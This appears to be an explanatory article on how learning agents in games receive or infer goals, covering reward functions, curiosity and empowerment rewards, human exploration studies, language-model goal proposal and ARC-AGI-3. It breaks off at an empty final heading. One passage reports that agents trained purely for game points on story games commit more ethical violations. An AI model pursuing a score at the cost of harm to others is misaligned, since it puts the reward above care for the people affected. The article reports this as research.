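# Goal Inference and Reward Specification for Learning Agents in Games with Implicit Objectives

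## What is an implicit objective in a game?

An implicit objective is a goal that matters in a game but that nobody has stated to the player in a form the player can score. Chess, by contrast, has an explicit objective. Article 1 of the International Chess Federation (FIDE) laws defines each player's aim as attacking the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move. A short program can test for this by checking that the king of the side to move is under attack and that every available move would leave it under attack. The Python library python-chess does this in one call.

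*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes a task for agents in Minecraft, a game of digging and building in a landscape of blocks. The agent has to create a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. A program could check whether water runs down a hillside where none ran before. But nobody has a short program that checks whether a picture is scenic, so the organisers planned to show people videos of two agents and ask which had done better.

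A person can act on either instruction as written, but a learning agent (a program that improves at a task through experience) usually cannot, because standard training requires someone to turn the goal into numbers first.

### How a learning agent receives its goal

That standard way is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At each step $t$, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state $S_t$, and picks an action $A_t$. The game then returns a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$, and a new state. In chess, the state is the board position plus a few facts the board does not show, such as whether each side may still castle, and an action is a legal move. The agent chooses actions using its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. It learns by changing this policy in response to the rewards.

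The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. It sits outside the agent. A designer writes it, and the agent can influence what it earns only by acting differently. What the agent tries to make large is the return, a weighted sum of all the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and when $\gamma$ is close to 1 a distant reward counts almost as much as an immediate one. A discount factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite in a game that never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Because most games involve chance, the agent looks for the policy with the highest average return.

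The discount factor can change what the agent learns to do. Suppose a designer wants a robot to get out of a maze and gives it a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at every other step. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), an escape after ten steps and an escape after a thousand both bring a return of 1, so the robot gains nothing by escaping sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return from the start is about 0.91 for the ten-step escape and about 0.00004 for the thousand-step escape. The designer also wanted the escape to be quick, which was an implicit objective even in such a simple task, and only the discount factor conveyed it to the robot.

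In chess, the natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with 0 for every move before the end. This reward function is correct but sparse, meaning that most steps give the learner no information about its progress. After winning in forty moves, the learner has thirty-nine zeros and a single 1, and must work out which moves deserve the credit. Every completed game of chess produces a result, but in a long adventure game, an agent that acts at random may never reach the first reward. If it has received only zeros, it has no grounds for preferring one action to another.

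A demonstration, which is a recording of somebody playing, can help here. It is stored as a sequence of states and the actions taken in them. The Minecraft recordings that Shah and colleagues offered to entrants hold a video frame and the player's key presses and mouse movements for every twentieth of a second. The simplest way to use such recordings is behavioural cloning, which needs no reward function. The agent learns to predict what the person would do in each state and then does it. The recordings contain information about the goal, since anybody who watched ten of them would see that they all end in a waterfall, but an agent can copy the actions without learning the goal. The cloned agent that Shah and colleagues supplied as a starting point approached waterfalls but seldom made one, which they thought was probably because placing water makes up a tiny fraction of the recorded actions.

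Reinforcement learning assumes that any goal can be expressed as maximizing the total of a single number over time, an assumption known as the reward hypothesis. Even if this is true, somebody has to find the number. Shah and colleagues point out that training treats the reward function as the sole authority on the best behaviour in every possible situation, although the person who wrote it may have had only a few situations in mind. It would be more sensible to treat it as possibly faulty evidence of what the designer wants. Taking the reward function literally works for winning at chess, but not for most of what people want from a game.

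### Five ways a goal can be related to a player

How a goal comes to be missing makes a large difference to what an agent can do about it.

In chess the goal is stated and scored, so nothing about it is missing. All the difficulty lies in playing well.

A puzzle game may come without any explanation. The player sees coloured blocks on a grid and finds that the arrow keys move one of them. The program contains an exact win condition (the state of play that it counts as success), such as every red block touching a wall, but the designers don't show it to the player. This is a hidden fixed goal, and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a test for AI systems made up entirely of such games. The player has to discover the one right answer by pressing keys and watching what happens, and the game confirms it when the level ends.

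For a reinforcement learner, chess is similar to a game with an implicit objective. In both, it learns what counts as winning from a number it receives at the end, not from a written rule about checkmate. In practice, the games differ mostly in how many attempts the learner gets. A program can play chess against itself millions of times, whereas a person facing a new puzzle is supposed to work it out in one sitting.

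An implicit objective can also be another player's unstated plan. Suppose two players are building a house in Minecraft, and one of them wants a stone ground floor with windows facing the lake but hasn't said so. The game has no test for whether the house matches what she wants, so her partner can't learn her plan from the game alone. The partner has to infer it from what she does, such as laying a row of stone or removing a wooden block the partner has just placed. This is harder to finish than a puzzle because no signal confirms a correct guess, and because she may change her mind or may not have decided on the roof yet. Shah and colleagues described a long-term hope that Minecraft agents would work out which large project people on a server were building and help with it. Researchers have since trained building assistants for a small version of this problem.

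A player alone in a new Minecraft world with no plan cannot discover her goal by exploring or by watching others, because she has none until she picks one. Minecraft played this way is an open-ended game, meaning that play can go on indefinitely and the game does not set one goal for every player. People pursue a wide variety of projects in it, which is why Shah and colleagues chose it for their competition. She may regret spending a month on a cathedral, but she cannot have been wrong about the goal in the way that a puzzle player can be wrong about the red blocks. An agent in her place needs some basis for choosing a goal, whether a person's instruction or a reward that the agent computes for itself.

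The last case is odd because the player has all the information. Suppose a story game awards ten points for betraying a companion to the guards. The player can see the score and knows how to raise it, but must judge whether to go after the points. Real games contain this conflict. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) went through the source code of 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s games company, and labelled the morally significant actions. In one game, the player earns reward for killing a lizard in a gruesome way. Along expert walkthroughs written to reach the full score, 17.2% of the rewarded actions were immoral, by a standard that includes any action with a bad side, even one that other considerations might outweigh.

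In this last kind of game, learning to score more points can lead an agent to behave less ethically. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained agents purely for points on ten story games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. The agents collected 29.67% of the available points, against 11.98% for random play, and committed 1.62 times as many ethical violations as the random player. Because violations are counted over a whole playthrough, some of that increase may come from reaching parts of the story with more opportunities for wrongdoing. Either way, training purely for points gives an agent no incentive to avoid violations.

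These cases classify how a player relates to a goal, so one game can fall under several of them. Minecraft has already appeared as a shared building site and as a solitary sandbox. It can also have a stated goal, as in a sister competition, MineRL Diamond, whose tasks have known reward functions. The cases can overlap, as when a partner makes up her plan while she builds.

Sorting the cases is still useful, because a remedy for one can be useless or harmful in another. An agent has to explore to work out an unexplained puzzle, but exploring doesn't reveal which windows a partner likes. Watching people play is a good way to learn what a partner wants, but in the Infocom games it would teach an agent to kill the lizard, because the experts who wrote the walkthroughs were trying to get the full score.

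### A missing goal and a missing skill

An agent that makes no progress in a game may not know what the goal is, or it may know the goal but be unable to reach it. Most people who pick up a Rubik's cube, for example, know exactly what a solved cube looks like but cannot solve one.

The agents that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on the Infocom adventures were largely in that position as well. Their reward was the game's own points, so the training signal contained the goal as the game defines it, but the best of them earned less than 4% of the points still available from where they started. Random play earned 0.88%. Text adventures take a person hours of thought, and these agents were small by today's standards. Rewriting the reward function would not have taught them to solve the puzzles. MineRL Diamond is hard for a similar reason. Its entrants have the reward functions but must learn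 the tasks with a fixed amount of computing and play.

An experimenter can tell the two failures apart by giving the agent the goal and changing nothing else, for example by telling the puzzle player that every red block must touch a wall, or by giving the building partner a blueprint. If the agent now succeeds, it lacked the goal. If it still fails, it lacks skill, though it may have lacked the goal too. Without such a comparison, a single score is hard to interpret. *ARC-AGI-3*, for instance, lists goal-setting as an ability separate from planning and execution, but its score counts the actions spent on all of these together. In the open sandbox, the comparison only makes sense once somebody has chosen a goal to give the agent. The comparison doesn't help in the story game, where the agent already has the score but lacks a reason to turn points down.

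Sparse reward somewhat blurs the line between stated and implicit objectives. Suppose a designer has written a good reward function, but the agent has never reached a state that earns any reward. The designer would say that the goal is there and that the agent isn't skilled enough at exploring to find it. But the agent has received no evidence about the goal, just as if there were no reward function. Whether a goal counts as stated therefore depends on who is supposed to have been told.

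An agent can also score well without being given the game's goal, and its score alone would not reveal this. In many of the old Atari video games that researchers use as tests, a player who does the wrong thing gets stuck or dies, which ends the attempt. Shah and colleagues point out that this is why agents driven only by curiosity, with no reward from the game, tend to score well on these games. Staying alive to see something new happens to take them in the direction that the designers wanted.

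## What do people and agents pursue when a game sets no goal?

When a game sets no goal, people make one up, usually without much trouble, as they do outside games. Gareth Wild, for example, set out to park in every space of one supermarket's car park. *Goals as reward-producing programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) contrasts his goal with those researchers usually give agents, such as putting a red cube on a blue one. A learning agent left alone in a game won't make up a goal unless somebody supplies a rule that makes some things more worth doing than others. Researchers have tried rewarding surprise and control, and more recently have let a language model suggest what to do next.

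### Games that people invent

Davidson and colleagues built a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked people online to propose a scored one-player game for it. They collected 98 games. In one, the player earns ten points for stacking five kinds of block in a fixed order, from a bridge at the bottom to a pyramid on top. In another, the player stands by the door next to a green golf ball and throws dodgeballs into a bin.

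People used much common sense in the task. They threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls. One participant who chose a large beach ball specified that it should land on the bin because it wouldn't fit inside. People also reused a few ideas often. When the researchers broke the games into logical parts, the five most common parts made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while half of the 126 distinct parts appeared only once.

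To compare the games in this way, the researchers first translated each one by hand into a small programming language. Each program is a reward function that scores a recording of somebody playing, except that it scores a whole stretch of play and not just a single step. Every program has one part that describes the relevant events and another that turns them into points, and it can also include instructions for setting up the room and a condition that ends the game.

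One of the simplest games is to throw a ball at a wall and catch it, or at least touch it, as it comes back, for one point each time. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same article, gives the program for this game. Its main lines work as follows.

| Line of the program | What it means |
|---|---|
| `(exists (?b - ball ?w - wall)` | Take any ball, b, and any wall, w. |
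| `(then` | The next three things must happen in this order. |
| `(once (agent_holds ?b))` | At some moment the player is holding the ball. |
| `(hold-while (and (not (agent_holds ?b)) (in_motion ?b)) (touch ?w ?b))` | The ball is then out of her hands and stays in motion, and during this time it touches the wall. |
| `(once (or (agent_holds ?b) (touch agent ?b)))` | She holds the ball again, or it touches her. |
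| `(count ballThrownToWallToAgent)` | The score is the number of times the whole sequence has happened. |

Suppose the player throws the ball at step 2, it hits the wall at step 6, and she catches it at step 10. She has completed the sequence and scores a point. If the ball stops on the carpet and she walks over to pick it up, she scores nothing, because the ball has to keep moving until it reaches her. The program also awards the point to a player who stands right up against the wall and lets the ball bump against it. The game's inventor may not have intended this, but the description allows it.

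To generate new games of the same kind, the researchers next needed a measure of how human a program looks. They described each program $g$ by 89 features $\phi(g)$, such as its size, whether any condition in it is redundant and how closely its parts are connected, and scored it with a weighted sum of these features, $f(g) = \theta \cdot \phi(g)$. They then damaged the real programs by replacing random pieces with random code, and chose weights $\theta$ that scored the real programs well above the damaged ones.

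A search procedure then looked for high-scoring programs, keeping an archive with one slot for each broad type of game. At each step, it took a program from the archive, changed it at random, and stored the new program if the slot for its type was empty or held a lower-scoring one. Without the slots, the archive might have filled with versions of throwing a ball into a bin.

Half of the 2,000 programs the search produced scored higher than the median human game, but this isn't strong evidence because the search was maximising that score. In a better test of whether people can tell the difference, Davidson and colleagues asked 100 new participants to rate a mixture of human and generated games on seven questions, including how fun, creative and human-like they were. Generated games that shared a slot with a human game didn't get significantly different ratings from human games on any question.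 But the raters often disagreed with each other, so the study could have missed a small difference.

Raters found generated games harder to understand, less fun and less human-like when they were of types that no participant had invented. In one of them, the player throws golf balls into a bin but loses four points for each ball that lands there. The generator works well when its games are close to the examples that people gave it, but games less like those examples tend not to make sense as a whole. Its scores also favour ordinary games, since games with higher scores got lower ratings for creativity.

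This study can't show what proportion of human goals could be written as programs, because its instructions called for a game with a score. Davidson and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to write a program for wanting to do well in school. The same would be true of the Minecraft competition's goal of taking a scenic picture of a waterfall.

### Recognising an invented goal

When a player invents a goal, it is implicit to everyone else. *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, a 2025 follow-up by Davidson, Todd and colleagues, tested whether a program can recognise such a goal from a few attempts at it. The setting is a two-dimensional physics game similar to Angry Birds, where each attempt is a single launch of a ball at a chosen power and angle. Participants tried out a level, invented a goal for it, assigned points and recorded at least six attempts.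 One goal gives ten points for landing the ball in a grey basket and two more for breaking a box. The researchers collected 394 goals.

With 100 levels of power and 360 angles, there are only 36,000 possible launches, so the researchers could simulate every launch and score it under each goal. People's ratings of difficulty after playing rose slightly with how much a small error in aim would lower the score (a correlation of 0.22), but their ratings before playing showed no such link. People often seem not to have known how hard their own goal was when they chose it.

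To infer a goal from a set of attempts $D = \{d_1, \dots, d_M\}$, the method compares how likely the attempts would be under each candidate goal $g$:

$$P(g \mid D) \propto \prod_{j=1}^{M} P(d_j \mid g)$$

The probability $P(d_j \mid g)$ is high when the launch $d_j$, or one very close to it, would score well under $g$. Smoothing over nearby launches accounts for people missing their targets. If five of six launches end up near the basket, a goal about the basket explains them better than a goal about touching every conveyor belt, even if none of the five went in.

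Davidson and colleagues gave the method two to eight goals that people had invented for the same level, along with the attempts at one of them. It picked the right goal more often than chance in every condition, but they described it as far from perfect. The task was easier than the one facing a building partner in Minecraft, who has no list of possible goals to choose from. The method assumes that people always try for the highest score, although someone teaching a game may miss on purpose to show what doesn't count.

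### What players look for when nobody keeps score

Asking people to invent a game may give them clearer goals than they would otherwise have. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) studied people who were simply playing. In the online game Little Alchemy 2, the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time, such as fire and earth to make lava. There are 720 elements to find, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. Players get no points, yet the 29,493 people in the dataset made an average of 158 attempts each, and 16 of them made more than 10,000.

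The researchers compared two explanations of how players choose what to combine. The first is that they are drawn to elements they haven't used much. This gives each element $e$ the value

$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e + 1}}$$

where $T$ is the number of attempts so far and $t_e$ is how often the player has chosen $e$. The second explanation is that players try to make elements that will let them make many more. Brändle and colleagues call this empowerment and measure it by counting. The element "human" leads to 83 others, while "alien" leads only to "UFO".

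Players can't see these counts, so the researchers trained neural networks to estimate from the meanings of the words which combinations would work and what they would produce. They then compared each combination a player chose with a random available one. Both explanations helped to predict the choice, but empowerment was the stronger predictor (a coefficient of 0.38 against 0.22). Players were also more likely to carry on after finding elements with many uses. Recent success in itself made them more likely to stop, perhaps because people like to finish on a success.

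Players' tendency to reuse whatever they used last had a larger coefficient than either of the other two predictors. The game encourages this habit by leaving elements on the screen after a failed attempt. Empowerment still predicted choices after the researchers accounted for it.

A player who has privately decided to make a solar cell will also favour useful elements along the way, so favouring them doesn't show that players seek options for their own sake. Brändle and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it for later work. It is hard to tell from their data whether a player values options or is following a plan.

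The researchers did test whether the pattern depends on knowing what the elements are. They built two versions of an earlier Little Alchemy game with the same underlying combinations. One kept the names and pictures, while the other, called Tiny Pixels, had scrambled pictures and nonsense names such as "Vode" and "Nank". In the first version, 97 people averaged 466 attempts and found 89 elements. In Tiny Pixels, 98 people averaged 159 attempts and found 28, and the preference for elements with many uses disappeared, though players still favoured elements they hadn't used much. The researchers paid participants in both versions for new elements, so these people weren't playing purely for their own reasons. But the comparison shows that the preference comes from knowledge players bring to the game. A player who sees "human" expects it to have many uses because of what she already knows about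 humans.

### Curiosity as prediction error

A newly trained agent is in the position of a Tiny Pixels player, only worse off, because it doesn't even know that objects persist when they leave the screen. It needs a rule that works without such knowledge. Intrinsic motivation is reward that an agent computes for itself, and a common version rewards it for being wrong about what will happen next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define this reward as

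$$r_t = -\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, $a_t$ is its action and $\phi$ is a function that condenses an observation into a shorter list of numbers. The probability $p$ comes from a model that the agent trains as it plays. The reward is high when the model gave the next observation a low probability. In practice, Burda and colleagues use $\lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$, the squared distance between the prediction $f(x_t, a_t)$ and the outcome $\phi(x_{t+1})$.

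When the agent opens a door for the first time, it predicts the room behind the door badly and earns a large reward. By the hundredth time, its prediction is good and the reward is close to zero, so the agent earns more reward by going somewhere else.

Burda and colleagues trained agents on only this reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They withheld the score and the signal that an attempt had ended, because this signal can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent that gets a point for every step it stays alive will learn to score well.

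Even so, the better of their two main versions scored more of the game's own points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In a few, such as Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play. In Super Mario Bros., an agent rewarded only for its own prediction errors discovered 11 levels. When two curious players faced each other in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the emulator malfunctioned.

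The Breakout agent shows how curiosity can replace a score. Each time the ball breaks a brick, the remaining pattern becomes more irregular and harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so it learns to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works this way in many games because designers lay them out so that a player who does well keeps meeting new things. If they are right, human goals still shaped what these agents learned, through level design. Minecraft's design gives a curious agent much less guidance.

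### The noisy television

A well-known weakness of prediction error as a reward is that it favours outcomes the agent can never learn to predict. If a television jumps to one of 100 channels at random whenever the agent presses a button, then even with a perfect model, the average reward per press is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its unpredictability. This is $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. A corridor that the agent has learned gives no reward, so an agent that maximises this reward will stay in front of the television.

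Burda and colleagues first trained agents in a maze of nine rooms with one reward, in the room furthest from the start. Agents with only that reward never found it, whereas agents with curiosity added usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action for changing the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

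*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both this problem and the first proposed solution to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. His solution was to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error rather than for the error itself. The agent then gets a reward for exploring a new room, because it gets better at predicting what is there, but none for watching the television, because its prediction error never falls.

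Another approach is to reward the agent for visiting states it has seldom visited. This avoids the television problem in small grid worlds, but in a game with realistic images the agent may never see exactly the same screen twice, so simple counting doesn't work. One of the versions that Burda and colleagues used trains the agent to ignore whatever its actions don't affect. This works for a television that flickers by itself, but fails once the agent holds the remote control, because its actions then affect the screen. The 2021 paper proposes estimating how much of the error comes from irreducible noise and no longer rewarding the agent for that part.

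### Control over what happens next

Empowerment, in its original mathematical sense, rewards the agent for influence over its surroundings. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, give the standard definition for a state $s$:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s) = \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a, s'} p(s' \mid a, s)\, p(a) \log \frac{p(s' \mid a, s)}{\sum_{a'} p(s' \mid a', s)\, p(a')}$$

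$I(S'; A \mid s)$ is the mutual information between the action $A$ and the next state $S'$. It measures how much an observer could learn about the agent's action by seeing only the next state. Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over all the ways the agent could divide its choices among its actions. Suppose the agent has four buttons. If each button lights a different lamp, the observer can always tell which one the agent pressed, and empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If all four light the same lamp, empowerment is zero.

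This definition largely solves the television problem. An agent that can either press the button or wait has two actions, so its empowerment is at most one bit, however many channels there are. Pressing the button changes the channel, but the agent can't choose which channel comes next, and empowerment counts only the outcomes it can choose.

The counts in Little Alchemy 2 are also called empowerment, but they measure something different. They give the number of different elements a player could make by combining one element with the others in the game, while the formula above measures how far the agent's choice of action decides the next state. Both measures reward having options but give no reason to prefer one option over another, so a Minecraft player who cared only about empowerment might collect every tool in the game and never start on the cathedral.

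### Which of these measures resembles human play?

Researchers can compare these measures without training a new agent for each one. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) recorded up to seven agents in each of three Atari games and a Minecraft task, which gave 26 pairs of agent and game. For each pair, they calculated how varied the agent's screens were (input entropy), how much the agent could have learned about the game's workings (information gain) and how much its actions influenced the next screen (a version of empowerment that uses the actions the agent took). They also measured how much the agent's screens overlapped with screens from recordings of people, after shrinking every screen to 8 × 8 pixels with four shades.

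| Measure | Correlation with overlap with human play | Correlation with the game's score |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| The game's score | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Variety, measured as entropy, tracked human play better than the score did, which suggests that people playing these games were doing more than chasing points. But one of the agents did nothing and came last on almost everything, which pushes all the correlations up. An agent that sees more screens also has more chances to see the ones that people saw, so part of entropy's lead may come from how the researchers measured overlap. They also didn't know what instructions the human players had received. In the Minecraft task, the agents' overlap with people was at most 0.00004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

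Lidayan and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with people who were definitely not given a goal. They showed 24 adults and 26 children what the buttons do in Crafter, a simplified 2D relative of Minecraft, and let them play for up to 20 minutes. They also trained agents on two intrinsic rewards, one for reaching the edge of familiar territory and one for variety. Adults explored better than these agents by every measure, and the agents needed more than 100 times as much play to approach human results.

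People who explored more successfully had higher entropy and empowerment. Information gain was not linked to success in this way, possibly because a player can score high on the measure used by trying every button on every object, even though most buttons do nothing. Entropy rose quickly, then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps look for variety early on and control later. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that children and adults are sensitive to controllability when they intervene to learn what causes what.

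Several details of the Crafter study complicate the idea that people explore by following a general measure of this kind. Many of the children talked to themselves as they played, and those who more often voiced goals, such as needing meat or wanting to get the tree, unlocked more of the game's achievements. The correlation was 0.8, but it rests on only ten children and the researchers call it preliminary. Asking questions aloud showed no such link. In addition, 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft before, so many of them knew without being told that players make pickaxes in games like this. The study also measured exploration mostly by a list of achievements drawn up by the game's author, which favours people who share his idea of what is worth doing.

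### Goals proposed by a language model

Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built for Minecraft in 2023, chooses an agent's tasks using what the language model GPT-4 learned about the game from its training text. At each stage, the software gives GPT-4 a description of what the agent is carrying, what is nearby and which tasks it has completed or failed. GPT-4 proposes the next task, such as making a stone pickaxe, and then writes code to carry it out. The tasks become harder as the agent completes more of them, and the researchers call the resulting sequence an automatic curriculum.

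OMNI, from Jenny Zhang and colleagues in the same year, deals with worlds with far too many possible tasks. An agent that practises whatever it is currently getting better at might spend its time on trivial variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. OMNI uses a language model to choose which of the learnable tasks are interesting, given what the agent can already do, and trains the agent on those. In a successor, OMNI-EPIC, the language model writes each new task as code, including the test for success. Its output is much like the programs in the bedroom study, a game together with its own way of scoring. Language models can also provide the reward itself by judging events during play, as in a system called Motif.

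These methods avoid getting stuck at the television, because a language model is unlikely to suggest changing channels forever. But their goals still come from people. Voyager gives GPT-4 a human-written overall aim, to discover as many different things as possible. GPT-4 then suggests steps towards that aim, based on its training on human writing, including what players have written about Minecraft. OMNI, short for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness", is explicitly designed to borrow human taste.

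Tiny Pixels showed that people also borrow, so borrowing is not a flaw in an agent that is supposed to play as people do. It becomes a problem when a game doesn't resemble anything people have written about. In the bedroom study, a generator that had learned from human games had a small version of this problem, producing incoherent games when it moved away from its examples.

Tiny Pixels would also be a good test for language models. If a model favours elements with many uses when they have real names but not when they have nonsense names, it is relying on the names to judge what is worth making. If it still favours those elements under nonsense names, it must be working out their value from the results of its own attempts.

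Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, come close to this test but use Little Alchemy 2 with its real element names. They gave four models from 2024 the rules, the task of finding new elements and 500 attempts. GPT-4o found 35 elements on average and two smaller Llama models found 25 and 9, while people found 42 in the same number of attempts. These three models mostly chose elements they hadn't used much and gave almost no weight to how many others an element could lead to. The fourth model, o1, which reasons at length before it answers, found 177 and favoured elements with many uses even more strongly than people did.

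Pan and colleagues' explanation, given in their title, is that the weaker models commit to a choice too early. In the larger Llama model, they found that layer 2 best matched how little an element had been used, while its usefulness was best matched only in layer 72. The signal that best predicted the choice was in layer 1. This is suggestive, but all the layers contribute to the answer, so an early match doesn't show that the model has already decided. It is also unclear where o1's preference for useful elements comes from. It could have worked out from their names which elements were useful, or remembered some of the many recipe lists that players have put online. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a higher score in the same game wouldn't show whether a model had reasoned or remembered.

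The instructions told the models in this experiment to find new elements, so the models didn't choose their own goal. A language model left to choose a goal in an empty Minecraft world can suggest what players generally like to do, which may be enough for an agent playing alone. But what players generally like is a poor guide to what the building partner has in mind, such as windows facing the lake.

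## Can an agent work out a goal that the game hides?

People who meet an unexplained game usually work out its goal by recognising what is on the screen. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a browser game in which the player must take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They told players to finish as quickly as possible but didn't tell them the goal. Players took only 1.8 minutes on average, since seeing a key and a door on the same screen makes the goal easy to guess.

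The researchers then redrew the game several times without changing how it works, and gave each version to 120 new players.

| What players saw | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The original pictures | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures that look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
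| Textured empty space, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks with decoy blocks all around them | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

The order in which players visited things is better evidence that they were missing the goal than their slower play is, because they also had to find out what would kill them and what they could climb. With the original pictures, nearly everybody reached the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did, and those who had the key then spent a larger share of their time getting to the door, apparently because they hadn't guessed that the key was for the door.

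Even plain blocks gave players a clue, because people treat anything that stands out as worth visiting. Adding decoy blocks removed this clue and slowed players down more than hiding what the objects were did.

A learning agent starts without this knowledge, so unfamiliar pictures don't put it at a disadvantage. In a smaller game where a robot has to reach a princess, people needed about 3,000 key presses with familiar pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. An agent that rewarded itself for its own prediction errors needed about 4 million with either.

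People's prior knowledge can also lead them to the wrong goal. In another game with a robot and a princess, Dubey and colleagues hid extra rewards in empty parts of the screen. The 30 people who played it went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Treating the goal as part of a theory

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) introduces EMPA, an agent that starts with some of this knowledge in a general form. EMPA assumes that a game contains several kinds of object, that things happen when objects touch, and that the player wins or loses when all objects of a certain kind are gone. It has to discover the details by playing.

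EMPA writes each possible set of details as a short program, or theory, $\theta$. The program specifies how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what ends the game. With only ten kinds of object, there are more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ such theories. EMPA compares them using Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\, p(\theta)$$

Here $s$ stands for all the game states so far and $a$ for all the actions so far. Every theory starts with the same probability $p(\theta)$, so one theory can become more probable than another only by better predicting what has happened.

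Suppose a game contains one yellow block and three blue ones. At the start, EMPA might win when no yellow blocks are left or when no blue blocks are left. It touches the yellow block, which disappears, but the game continues, so removing yellow is not the winning condition. If the game ends in a win when the last blue block disappears, the theory that contains `WIN IF count(BLUE) == 0` has predicted the result.

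To get such evidence quickly, EMPA plans ways to bring together kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch. These plans can be long. In the game Bait, for example, the player has to push boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, which unlocks the exit. An agent acting at random rarely gets that far, so it is unlikely to find out how to win. EMPA failed badly in games like this one when the researchers replaced its planned exploration with random exploration.

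Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with people on 90 games, with 20 human players per game. Every object was a plain coloured block, so players couldn't recognise a key or a door. The researchers measured efficiency by how much of a game each player completed and how few steps that took. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency in 79 games. Double DQN, a reinforcement learner without EMPA's built-in assumptions, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games.

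EMPA had a lot of help, however. It receives a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and writes its theories in part of the language that the designers used to write the games. It also considers only endings in which some count reaches zero. It could never work out the goal of a puzzle where every red block has to touch a wall, because none of its theories can describe that goal. The researchers say this restriction would be easy to relax, but they leave open whether the approach would work in games that fit EMPA's assumptions less well.

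### The games in ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3*, the test made up of unexplained puzzle games, required every game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set, which makes it hard to list the possible goals in advance. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are private, harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. Half of these, the semi-private games, are for testing commercial models.

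At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, sometimes with a short animation. A game offers some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The designers ruled out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green meaning "go". Players are therefore in much the same position as the people who saw plain blocks in Dubey and colleagues' game. They can still see that objects are distinct and expect similar ones to behave alike.

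Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial that introduces the controls without words, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) gives the hidden goals of three games. In ls20, for example, the player moves around a map and has to alter a symbol until it matches another object, then bring it to that object. In vc33, the player changes the volume of objects until they reach set heights.

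A language model taking the test gets some information about the goal. Its instructions tell it that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. After each action, it sees which level it is on but never its score, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The level number works like a sparse reward, because it goes up only after the player meets the win condition. Even then, the player may not know which feature of the final screen mattered.

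### What the score measures

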